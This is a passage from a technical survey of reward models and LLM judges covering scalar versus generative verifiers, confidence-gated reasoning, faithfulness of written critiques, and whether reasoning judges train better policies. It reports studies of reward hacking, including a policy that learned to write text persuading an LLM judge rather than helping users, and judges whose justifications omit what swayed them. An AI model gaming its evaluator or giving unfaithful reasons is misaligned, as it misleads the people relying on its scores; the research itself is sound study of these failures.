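On its own, the scalar model did worse than a simple vote. With 32 solutions per problem, the solution it scored highest was right 60.8% of the time, while simply taking the most common answer was right 66.6% of the time. A larger pool gives more chances for a wrong solution to get a very high score. The researchers therefore combined the scores with the vote. If $n_a$ of the $N$ solutions give answer $a$, and their average score is $\bar{r}_a$, the answer's value is

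$$\bar{r}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

Suppose only one of 32 solutions gives a particular answer, and that solution scores 0.95. The penalty is 0.87, which leaves 0.08. Another answer appears in 15 solutions with an average score of 0.70. Its penalty is only 0.11, which leaves 0.59, so it is chosen. This method raised accuracy to 69.1%. A similar method combined Heimdall's scores with the vote.

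Writing 32 solutions took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with the scalar model added 2%. Having Heimdall check each solution once added 155%, nearly 76 times as many operations as the scalar scoring. The difference in time was even larger. On one H100 graphics processor, writing the solutions took 24 minutes, scoring them with the scalar model took 1.7 seconds, and two written checks of each solution took 57 minutes.

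Heimdall, the generative verifier, made the best use of compute when it checked each solution twice. Even then, the scalar model combined with voting was more accurate at every compute budget below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the amount needed to write 35 solutions. Measured by time, it was more accurate below 22.5 minutes. Above those points, writing more solutions added little, and carefully checking the existing ones helped more. When Heimdall checked each solution only once, the scalar model with voting was more accurate at every size tested, up to 128 solutions.

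The scalar system's largest reported advantage in the paper is 15.3 points, at a budget of 13.8 minutes. At 15.7 minutes, the advantage is down to 2.8 points. According to the paper's timings, 13.8 minutes is about enough for the generative system to write and check one or two solutions, while the scalar system can choose among 16, so the advantage comes mostly from having more solutions to choose from.

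This study equalised computation but not other conditions, since the two verifiers differed in size, base model and training. Its result helps in deciding how to use a fixed amount of computation, but may not carry over to chat. Voting is possible in mathematics because different solutions can share a final answer, whereas good replies to a request for advice rarely match. Without the vote, the scalar verifier's choice from 32 solutions still beat a single unchecked solution, which was right 51.9% of the time.

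### Writing only when the quick verdict is uncertain

Many comparisons are easy and don't need a written judgement. F/S-RM and a similar model, CAMEL, therefore output a one-token verdict first and write out their reasoning only if that verdict looks uncertain.

**F/S-RM.** The model computes the probabilities of "A" and "B" and derives two measures of confidence:

$$C_1 = |P(\text{A}) - P(\text{B})|, \qquad C_2 = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t} -\log P(t),$$

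where $t$ runs over the 20 most likely tokens other than "A" and "B". A low $C_1$ means that the model can't decide between the responses. A low $C_2$ means that some probability has leaked to tokens that aren't verdicts at all. The model reasons in writing only if both measures are below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average on training pairs that the fast mode judged correctly. To start the reasoning, the system appends the word "tie" to the prompt, so the model can reuse its computation from the first reading.

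With the 8-billion-parameter model, this rule gave an average accuracy of 84.3, compared with 84.2 for reasoning every time, and saved 22.5% of the tokens and 27.1% of the time. Most of the saving came from easy material, with 39.1% of tokens saved on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench. An average judgement still took 19 seconds, whereas a one-token verdict took about 0.12 seconds. The hybrid is therefore faster than a judge that always writes, but much slower than a scalar model.

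The rule rarely skipped reasoning that would have helped. The model stopped after one token on 5,687 of 14,632 comparisons. It was wrong on 214 of these, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of those errors.

Reasoning can also make a verdict worse. On JudgeBench, it corrected a wrong fast verdict in 25.7% of cases and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 18.1%. Wu and colleagues point out that a perfect rule for choosing between the two modes would reach 90.3% accuracy on this benchmark, compared with the hybrid's 73.0%. A real rule probably can't achieve that. Two judges as accurate as the fast and slow modes, but with unrelated mistakes, would have at least one correct verdict about 90% of the time, so the 90.3% figure isn't evidence of a pattern that a better rule could exploit.

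**CAMEL.** Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, use a simpler rule with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their measure of confidence is

$$c = \left|\log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}\right|,$$

and the model stops if $c$ is at least 5, which means that it considers one verdict at least 148 times as likely as the other. Otherwise it writes a reflection and gives a second verdict, which may differ from the first.

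A model could learn to always defend its first verdict. To prevent this, the researchers put every training pair in the data twice, once with "A" filled in as the first verdict and once with "B". Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the final verdict, so in half the examples the model had to reverse the first verdict to earn the reward.

CAMEL's average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 76.8% with one token, 81.1% with the confidence rule and 82.9% with a reflection every time, so the rule kept about 70% of the benefit of reflection. Zhu and colleagues report that CAMEL with this rule beat two 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 models on RewardBench and RM-Bench with far fewer tokens. The RM-R1 model based on DeepSeek-R1 writes about 900 to 1,100 tokens per judgement. CAMEL's lead in accuracy is less certain, because the F/S-RM paper lists that model at 83.9% on RM-Bench,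 above CAMEL's 81.9% with the rule.

The paper describes its 82.9% as 3.2 points better than any previous model's score, but its table also leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. The scalar version built on Qwen3-8B averages 83.2% on the same benchmarks with a little over half as many parameters.

In CAMEL's control experiments, writing a reflection improved accuracy much more after reinforcement learning. After only ordinary fine-tuning on preference labels, adding a reflection raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 76.4%, so the model needed training to reflect well. After reinforcement learning without the filled-in verdicts, it scored 79.2% with one token and 82.7% with a reflection. The full method scored only 0.2 points higher, at 82.9%, which casts doubt on the paper's claim that the filled-in verdicts are crucial. Without them, almost all of the gain from reflection came from JudgeBench, where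 accuracy rose from 62.9% to 74.2%. Accuracy rose by half a point on RM-Bench and fell by 1.2 points on RewardBench.

An ordinary scalar model can also flag uncertain comparisons, because CAMEL's $c$ corresponds to the size of the gap between two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Wu and colleagues cite a similar system, in which an 8-billion-parameter reward model handles the comparisons with low uncertainty and sends the others to DeepSeek-R1. At its best setting, the system scored 91.6% on RewardBench, slightly below F/S-RM, and 81.9% on RM-Bench, 6 points below F/S-RM.

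## Does the written critique explain the score?

A reward model can write a sensible critique and give an accurate score, yet the critique may misrepresent how the model arrived at that score. A critique is plausible if it sounds right to a reader, agrees with human judgement if it gives the reasons a careful person would give, and is faithful if it reflects what determined the score. Only a faithful critique explains the score, and a critique can be plausible or agree with human judgement without being faithful.

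*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example of how a faithful critique can differ from the one most people would write. A user says that a presentation went terribly. One response offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, and the other lectures the user about anxiety and the brain. A judge prefers the sympathetic response, but its critique cites the easy-to-scan bullet points as the reason. Most people would have mentioned the sympathy. If the bullet points really did decide the judge's preference, the critique is faithful, and one that praised the sympathy would be unfaithful even though it would sound better and agree with human judgement.

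Plausibility is the easiest property for an explanation to achieve. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language-model judges rated explanations that 20 models had given for denying requests. The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. But their ratings barely separated the faithful explanations from the others, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

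### Do judges give the reasons that people give?

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured agreement with human reasons. The researchers started with the HelpSteer3 dataset, whose annotators explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped vague remarks and repetitions. The researchers kept examples with three to seven points.

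The judge under test lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict. A second language model scores how well each reason matches each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a judge gains nothing by writing one broad sentence that touches on everything. Let $S_k$ be the highest total score that such a one-to-one matching can reach on example $k$, and let $n_k$ be the number of human points. The measure, called rationale consistency, is the average over all $N$ examples:

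$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

In one example, a user wants advertisements for something called "Tips", with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. Response A has four slogans with hashtags. Response B has three slogans under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The human annotators preferred B and made four points:

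- A never mentions the name "Tips".
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- A exceeds 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B, so a test of verdicts alone would give them the same mark. The critique from o3-mini, the smaller model, cited B's heading, emoji and clear labels as strengths and matched none of the four human points. The critique from o3 matched three of the four: the missing name, the broken limit and B's missing message.

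The full test of 19 models showed the same gap between accuracy and rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its consistency was also much lower. Even the best models had a consistency of only about 0.4.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same points a second person would list. The limit of five reasons lowers it a little, because when a person lists seven points, the judge can match at most five. But the measure doesn't penalise bad reasons, so a judge that finds two of four human points and invents three more reasons scores 0.5, the same as if those three were sound.

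The ranking of models seems reliable. Replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores ($R^2$ = 0.98), and the ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

Wang and colleagues describe right answers for wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment", but the term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training because it is hiding a different goal. Apparently, o3-mini looked at the heading instead of counting the characters, and nothing in the study suggests that it had a hidden goal.

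### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The Qwen team then trained judges to give human-like reasons, using GRPO and the explanations in HelpSteer3. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a bonus for critiques that resemble human ones, but here the two parts of the reward multiply:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} m_j P_j$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so the reward is 0 when the verdict is wrong, even if the reasons are good. The number of human points is $n$. For the $j$-th reason in the judge's list, $m_j$ is 1 if the reason matches a human point and 0 if it doesn't, and $P_j$ is the share of the first $j$ reasons that match. Because of $P_j$, the reward is higher when matching reasons come earlier in the list. Suppose a judge finds three of four human points and reaches the right verdict. The reward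 is 0.75 if those three reasons come first, and 0.36 if two irrelevant reasons come before them.

The larger of the two judges, built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained more, 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench. The paper calls its results state of the art, but its table omits Skywork-Reward-V2, whose experimental scalar version scored higher on both benchmarks.

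Training the judge on both reasons and verdicts raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 21%. Before training, about 18% of the judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other. That share rose to 62% after training on verdicts alone and fell to almost zero after training on reasons as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verdict-only judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That would make its reasons unfaithful, but one-sided praise is only indirect evidence, since a judge could write such praise and still base its verdict on it.

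The team also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them. It had learned to write the reasons people give without using them to decide. This is the clearest sign in the study that human-like reasons can be unfaithful.

### Right verdicts that fail a test of reasons

R-Align marks each critique as pass or fail. Gemini 3 Pro first writes a reference explanation for every comparison, then picks out the decisive factors in that explanation and checks whether the judge's critique names them. Lai and colleagues call a right verdict with a failed critique "spurious correctness". On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B chose the right response 74.1% of the time, but its critique failed in 40.0% of those cases, so only 44.5% of its judgements had both the right verdict and a critique that passed.

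RRM-32B, the reinforcement-trained judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, had almost the same accuracy, 74.7%, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts failed. Stronger general models had much lower failure rates, 11.7% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when both reasoned before answering. Lai and colleagues say that reasoning first reduces failures, and it did for most of the models they compared, but DeepSeek-V3.2 failed more often with reasoning on all three benchmarks.

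The references are only partly based on human explanations. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined the annotators' comments into one explanation. The other two benchmarks have no comments, so Gemini wrote a justification after seeing only the label. Gemini also graded the critiques, so its own failure rate of 5.6% on HelpSteer3 is uninformative. Its grades agreed well with human annotators' grades (F1 of 0.90), but the check covered only 53 critiques.

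Lai and colleagues train a judge by rewarding it only when its verdict is right and its critique passes. The table compares this approach with the Qwen results, in percentages.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts alone | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points matched, HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Human points matched, creative writing (Wang and colleagues) | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
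| Right verdicts with failed critiques, 14B judge, HelpSteer3 (Lai and colleagues) | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Right verdicts with failed critiques, 8B judge, HelpSteer3 (Lai and colleagues) | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |

In both studies, a judge's accuracy on labels was a poor guide to the quality of its reasons, and rewarding the reasons improved them. Rewarding verdicts alone usually made the reasons worse, although the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge improved slightly on HelpSteer3 and got worse on the other two benchmarks. On creative writing, however, which the judge hadn't trained on, rewarding reasons mainly prevented a decline, and agreement ended only 1.4 points above where it started.

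It is less clear that better reasons bring better verdicts. R-Align's 14-billion-parameter judge reached 76.3% accuracy on HelpSteer3, less than a percentage point above the verdict-only version. *EnGRICH* tested the Qwen reward for reasons on two other base models. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 65.9% with or without the reward on one model, and 66.6% with it and 67.4% without it on the other. The comparison was uneven because the reward needs human explanations, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. EnGRICH's own method, which can use all the pairs, raised the averages to 69.2% and 70.3%.

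Both the Qwen measure and R-Align compare a critique with a reference, but neither changes the critique to test whether the score depends on it. In the advertisement example, o3-mini's critique may well be faithful, since a judge that relied on the heading and the emoji would plausibly mention them. If so, the critique would get 0 out of 4 despite accurately describing how the judge made a poor decision.

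Even the reasons people give may not explain their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then justified their choices. Four times per participant, the justification page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and rejected the one that wrongly says Lucifer is a planet. When that answer was shown as their choice, they praised it as "specific and accurate". People who can justify a choice they never made may also misreport their reasons for choices they did make.

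### What happens when researchers change the critique?

A direct test of faithfulness would keep the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ fixed, replace the critique $z$ with an altered version $z'$, and compute the change in the score:

$$\Delta = r(x,y,z') - r(x,y,z)$$

One test is to alter the critique and see whether the score changes. The altered critique might reverse one claim, leave it out, or be one written for a different response. The test takes little compute, because a model like CLoud needs only one more forward pass to score the altered text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the general principle that if a model's answers hardly change when its written reasoning is altered, that reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached them.

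Few published studies seem to have done this with reward models. CLoud became less accurate when trained on another model's critiques, which suggests that its score depends on the critique but doesn't show which statements matter. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments that change something else.

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this by replacing a judge's intermediate steps, though those steps are vectors rather than text. The judge was trained to produce a sequence of vectors about one ninth as long as the written evaluation it replaces. For 398 pairs of responses from RewardBench, the researchers changed one criterion in the judge's rubric (the list of criteria for the task) to favour a particular response, and had the judge produce its vectors under the changed rubric. When they inserted those vectors after a prompt containing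 the original rubric, the judge's preference moved towards the favoured response.

So a judge's intermediate steps can determine its verdict. Here the steps are vectors, which nobody can read directly. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn them back into text, but that text is a reconstruction and would need its own test of faithfulness. Their 8-billion-parameter judge was about as accurate as one that wrote its evaluation in words (69.0% against 68.1%), so intermediate steps don't have to be readable to help.

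Wu also had 15 language models choose between two responses and then told them, falsely, that they had chosen the other one. With their written reasons still in the conversation, nine of the models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time. In the most striking case, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first answer contained only the choice. But removing the reasons significantly raised acceptance in only four of the 15 models and lowered it in one, while six almost always caught the error either way. The experiment also tests whether a judge uses its reasons to defend a verdict later, not whether it used them to reach the verdict.

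*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) added false date or author labels, which shouldn't affect the judgment, to pairs of answers. When the first answer was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a date or author label in any justification. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

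This is good evidence that the justifications were incomplete. But the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so unlike in a reward model that writes first, the reason couldn't have influenced the verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that this kind of test is too strict, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

A critique written before the score can still leave out something that affected the score. A date label could make a judge write a more favorable critique, which could then raise the score. Changing the critique would change the score, so the critique would pass the direct test, but a reader wouldn't learn that the date had any influence.

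*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a stricter judging procedure meant to prevent such effects. Five judge models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared summaries that said the same thing in different words. Each summary was labelled as the work of either a language model or an older program. The judges first saw swapped labels and then the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, and a prompt that listed criteria to consider barely helped. When they had to write notes with supporting quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

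Some of that stability may come from ties. Without labels, the judges that worked from fixed notes called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs a tie, while the ordinary prompt produced almost none. A tie is the right answer for these pairs, but it may also make a judge less likely to switch sides. The judge was told to use only its notes, but the scoring prompt still contained the summaries and labels, so it could have used those too. A stronger design would give the scoring step only the notes.

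**Changing the network's internal state.** *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) changed the verdicts of 41 judges by editing their hidden states while they ran. The paper distinguishes between information that a network contains, information that can influence its verdict when a researcher changes it, and information that the network used. Its experiments don't establish use. On a benchmark where the better answer looks worse, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, but a small classifier that read their hidden states reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the effects of length and other surface features. A judge's hidden states can therefore represent a flaw that doesn't decide its verdict. A critique that mentioned such a flaw would describe the response accurately but mislead readers about the reason for the score.

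Reinforcement learning may make such gaps more common. *RFEval* (2026) edited the reasoning of general reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, and that accurate answers don't guarantee faithful reasoning. Those models weren't judges, but the reward models discussed earlier are trained similarly, with rewards that depend mostly or entirely on the verdict.

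### What can a reader do with an unfaithful critique?

A reader can check a critique's claims about the response whether or not those claims caused the score, but can't check a score of 2.3 in the same way. For example, o3's critique of response A includes the claim that the slogans exceed the 100-character limit. Counting the characters shows that three of the four slogans are too long with their hashtags and none is without them, so the objection depends on whether hashtags count.

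A developer can also test a critique by using it to revise the answer. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), several language models revised their answers using critiques from different judges. All of the models improved with CompassJudger-2's critiques, while another judge's critiques often made the answers worse. In a similar test on mathematics, code and chat, EnGRICH's critiques improved answers more than critiques from judges trained on verdicts alone. A critique that helps a writer fix an answer is useful even if the reward model based its score on something else.

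Judges check explanations more reliably when asked a specific question, though the choice of judge still matters. The judges in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* approved nearly every explanation when asked whether its reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, two of the three separated good explanations from bad ones well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.92, but the third reached only 0.67.

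*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to connect such checks to the score. Given an explanation that a certain quality led to the higher score, an editor adds that quality to the losing response or removes it from the winning one, and the reward model scores the edited version. In the advertisement example, one could add the missing name, "Tips", to each of A's slogans. If the score didn't rise, the missing name probably wasn't why A lost, even if the critique gave it as the reason. The reward model being tested doesn't have to write the explanation, so the method also works for scalar models.

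Checking a critique's claims can catch false statements but not omissions. Even if GPT-4o was right about the clarity of every answer it praised, a reader who verified each sentence would not have learned that a date label could change the verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues found this by swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts, which did not require reading the justifications.

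## Do reward models that write text train better policies?

A reward model that writes before scoring might train a better policy even if its text doesn't explain the score. Some leading developers have already switched. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes post-training without scalar reward models. On tasks that a program can't check, the policy judges responses using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, describe a similar change in Kimi K3, whose judge writes a rubric and then ranks responses in a tournament. DeepSeek reports better performance with few human annotations, but its account of the method doesn't include a comparison with a scalar model, so evidence on whether writing helps has to come from smaller experiments.

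### Why accuracy on a fixed test can mislead

A benchmark measures a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new responses, and the kinds that the reward model overrates become more common.

Suppose one in a thousand of the policy's responses has a flaw that the reward model mistakes for a merit, so these responses score 1 point higher than all the others. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the mistake would barely change a benchmark score. But reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a flawed response by $e^{1/0.1}$, or about 22,000. If training reaches its optimum, 96% of the policy's responses will have the flaw.

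Two judges with the same error rate can also do different amounts of damage. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* shows this for DPO. Let Δ be how much the policy has come to favour the better response of a pair, measured in log-probability relative to the reference model. A wrong label changes the slope of the loss by

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\, \nabla \Delta.$$

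The size and direction of $\nabla \Delta$ depend on the pair, so it matters which pairs a judge gets wrong as well as how many.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. If $V$ is the average variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times larger. In an extreme case, a policy trained with a perfectly accurate reward model improves far more slowly than one trained with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly. That case assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for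 every response, but variance also affected learning speed in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model for training depends on the policy.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5%. The policies trained with PPO using these models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the highest-scoring policy.

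A reward model's benchmark accuracy can better predict how well the trained policy does when the benchmark resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark.

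### More accurate judges, worse stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares judges that reason with judges that don't, using pairs of short stories. Reddit users wrote both stories in a pair for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes is labelled as better. The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to serve as the gold evaluator. Its verdicts, which it gives without reasoning, matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to relabel about 22,000 other pairs and trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on them.

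They trained two kinds of judge at each size. Answer-only judges learned by ordinary fine-tuning to output "A" or "B". Thinking judges write out their reasoning first, and GRPO rewarded them for correct verdicts. The researchers settled on GRPO after comparing four versions of a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge:

| Training of the thinking judge | Agreement with the gold evaluator (%) |
|---|---|
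| None | 60.0 |
| Imitating its own successful reasoning | 60.7 |
| Imitating the reasoning of a standard Qwen3-32B | 64.7 |
| GRPO | 83.2 |

On the fixed test, the thinking judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies with online DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and a DPO update made the preferred story more likely. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the researchers discarded the pair. Every ten steps, they sampled stories from the policy and used the gold evaluator's comparisons to give each stage of training an Elo rating.

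The table shows the highest rating that each policy reached with the answer-only judge, minus the highest it reached with the thinking judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Difference in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
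| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. The mean difference is 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only the noise in the gold evaluator's comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run, so a second run might give a different gap.

Policies trained with thinking judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges. In one typical case of over-optimisation, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With the same size of judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked much earlier, at about step 130. Larger policies may find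 a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the study doesn't test this.

More training could make a thinking judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One judge was right 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of GRPO and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

The size of the judge mattered about as much as its type. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Doubling the size of the policy instead raised it to 1,736. Because an answer-only verdict takes little computation, a developer could use the computation saved to run a larger judge.

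### How far to trust the gold evaluator

Stories with high gold ratings could still be repetitive. The best version of one policy trained with an answer-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. Anyone who read a few of them would notice, but the gold evaluator compares only two stories for one prompt at a time, so it can't detect an opening that recurs across prompts.

The study also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because its two kinds of judge had different training objectives and it didn't include an answer-only judge trained with GRPO. The gold evaluator was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges that it doesn't share with the thinking ones. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that trained judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from when they score unfamiliar stories.

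In a follow-up, a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, using 40 prompts in each of two settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%), which the researchers call inconclusive. But the gold ratings for those two settings imply about 60 wins out of 80, so the second judge probably favored the answer-only policy's stories less strongly than the gold evaluator did, if it favored them at all.

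*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is another example of how much the choice of evaluator matters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred a rubric-trained policy's answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 comparisons on research questions, but a second evaluator, GPT-5.6-luna, did not prefer them. Only 0% to 1% of the answers DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred passed a redundancy check, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers.

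### An experiment with the opposite result

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning judges trained better policies than non-reasoning judges. The study's gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that reasons before scoring a response from 0 to 9. Its scores on responses to general user requests were used to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly, while reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies, also with GRPO.

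Every non-reasoning judge led to severe over-optimisation. The policies eventually earned nearly the maximum score from the judge used to train them, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did a drift penalty. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers then varied the judges to find out what caused the difference. The table shows agreement with the gold evaluator as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

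| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| 14B, score only, with the gold evaluator's rubrics | 89.7 | Same pattern |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Same pattern |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on the fixed test was again a poor predictor of policy quality. The judge with rubrics agreed with the gold evaluator most often, but the policies trained with it still learned to exploit it. The judge with the lowest agreement in the table trained policies that the gold evaluator rated highly. Rubrics gave the 14-billion-parameter judge criteria to apply, but they weren't a substitute for reasoning. The length of the reasoning also mattered. Judges that imitated reasoning of about 43 tokens led to worse over-optimisation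 than judges that imitated about 200 tokens, which in turn did worse on average than judges that imitated about 980.

Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's outputs and found that it had learned to write text that persuades a language-model judge to give a high score, instead of text that helps the user. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy, and gpt-oss-120b continued to reward it after they rewrote the judge's instructions to guard against it. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used as a judge in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3.

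The rising gold scores therefore aren't evidence of better responses. The reasoning judges probably passed on more of the gold evaluator's preferences, including its weaknesses, and the policy learned to exploit a weakness that the judges and the evaluator shared. The other two policies scored lower on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to differences in the starting models.

### Why the two studies disagree

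The most promising explanation is how the judges were trained. Liu and colleagues' successful judges learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning. The thinking judges in the story experiment couldn't, because their gold evaluator writes no reasoning, and they were trained with GRPO alone. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, the resulting policies also over-optimised.

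The choice of gold evaluator may also explain part of the conflict. An answer-only evaluator rated policies trained with answer-only judges higher, and a reasoning evaluator rated policies trained with reasoning judges higher. Both results could arise if an evaluator scores policies higher when they were trained with its own kind of judge. Having both evaluators and people rate both sets of policies would test this.

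The experiments also differed in length and method. The story policies trained for about 460 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues saw the fastest gains after step 700, though the steps differ in size between the two experiments. DPO has a built-in penalty for drifting from the reference model, and Liu and colleagues normally used no such penalty. Scoring responses singly instead of in pairs is a less likely cause, because Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges had the same advantage when they compared responses in pairs, although training a policy this way took roughly six times as long.

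### Why a verdict's probability makes a poor reward

A judge that compares two responses outputs the letter of the better one, but GRPO needs a number for each response. One common solution is to compare every response with a fixed reference response and use the probability the judge gives to the response's letter as its reward. This probability takes a range of values when the judge answers immediately, but it is usually close to 0 or 1 when the judge writes out its reasoning first.

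*RRC* measured the probability of a positive verdict from a judge that reasons about a single response before scoring it. The probability was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that the probabilities are extreme because the reasoning already states the conclusion, and the verdict token only copies it.

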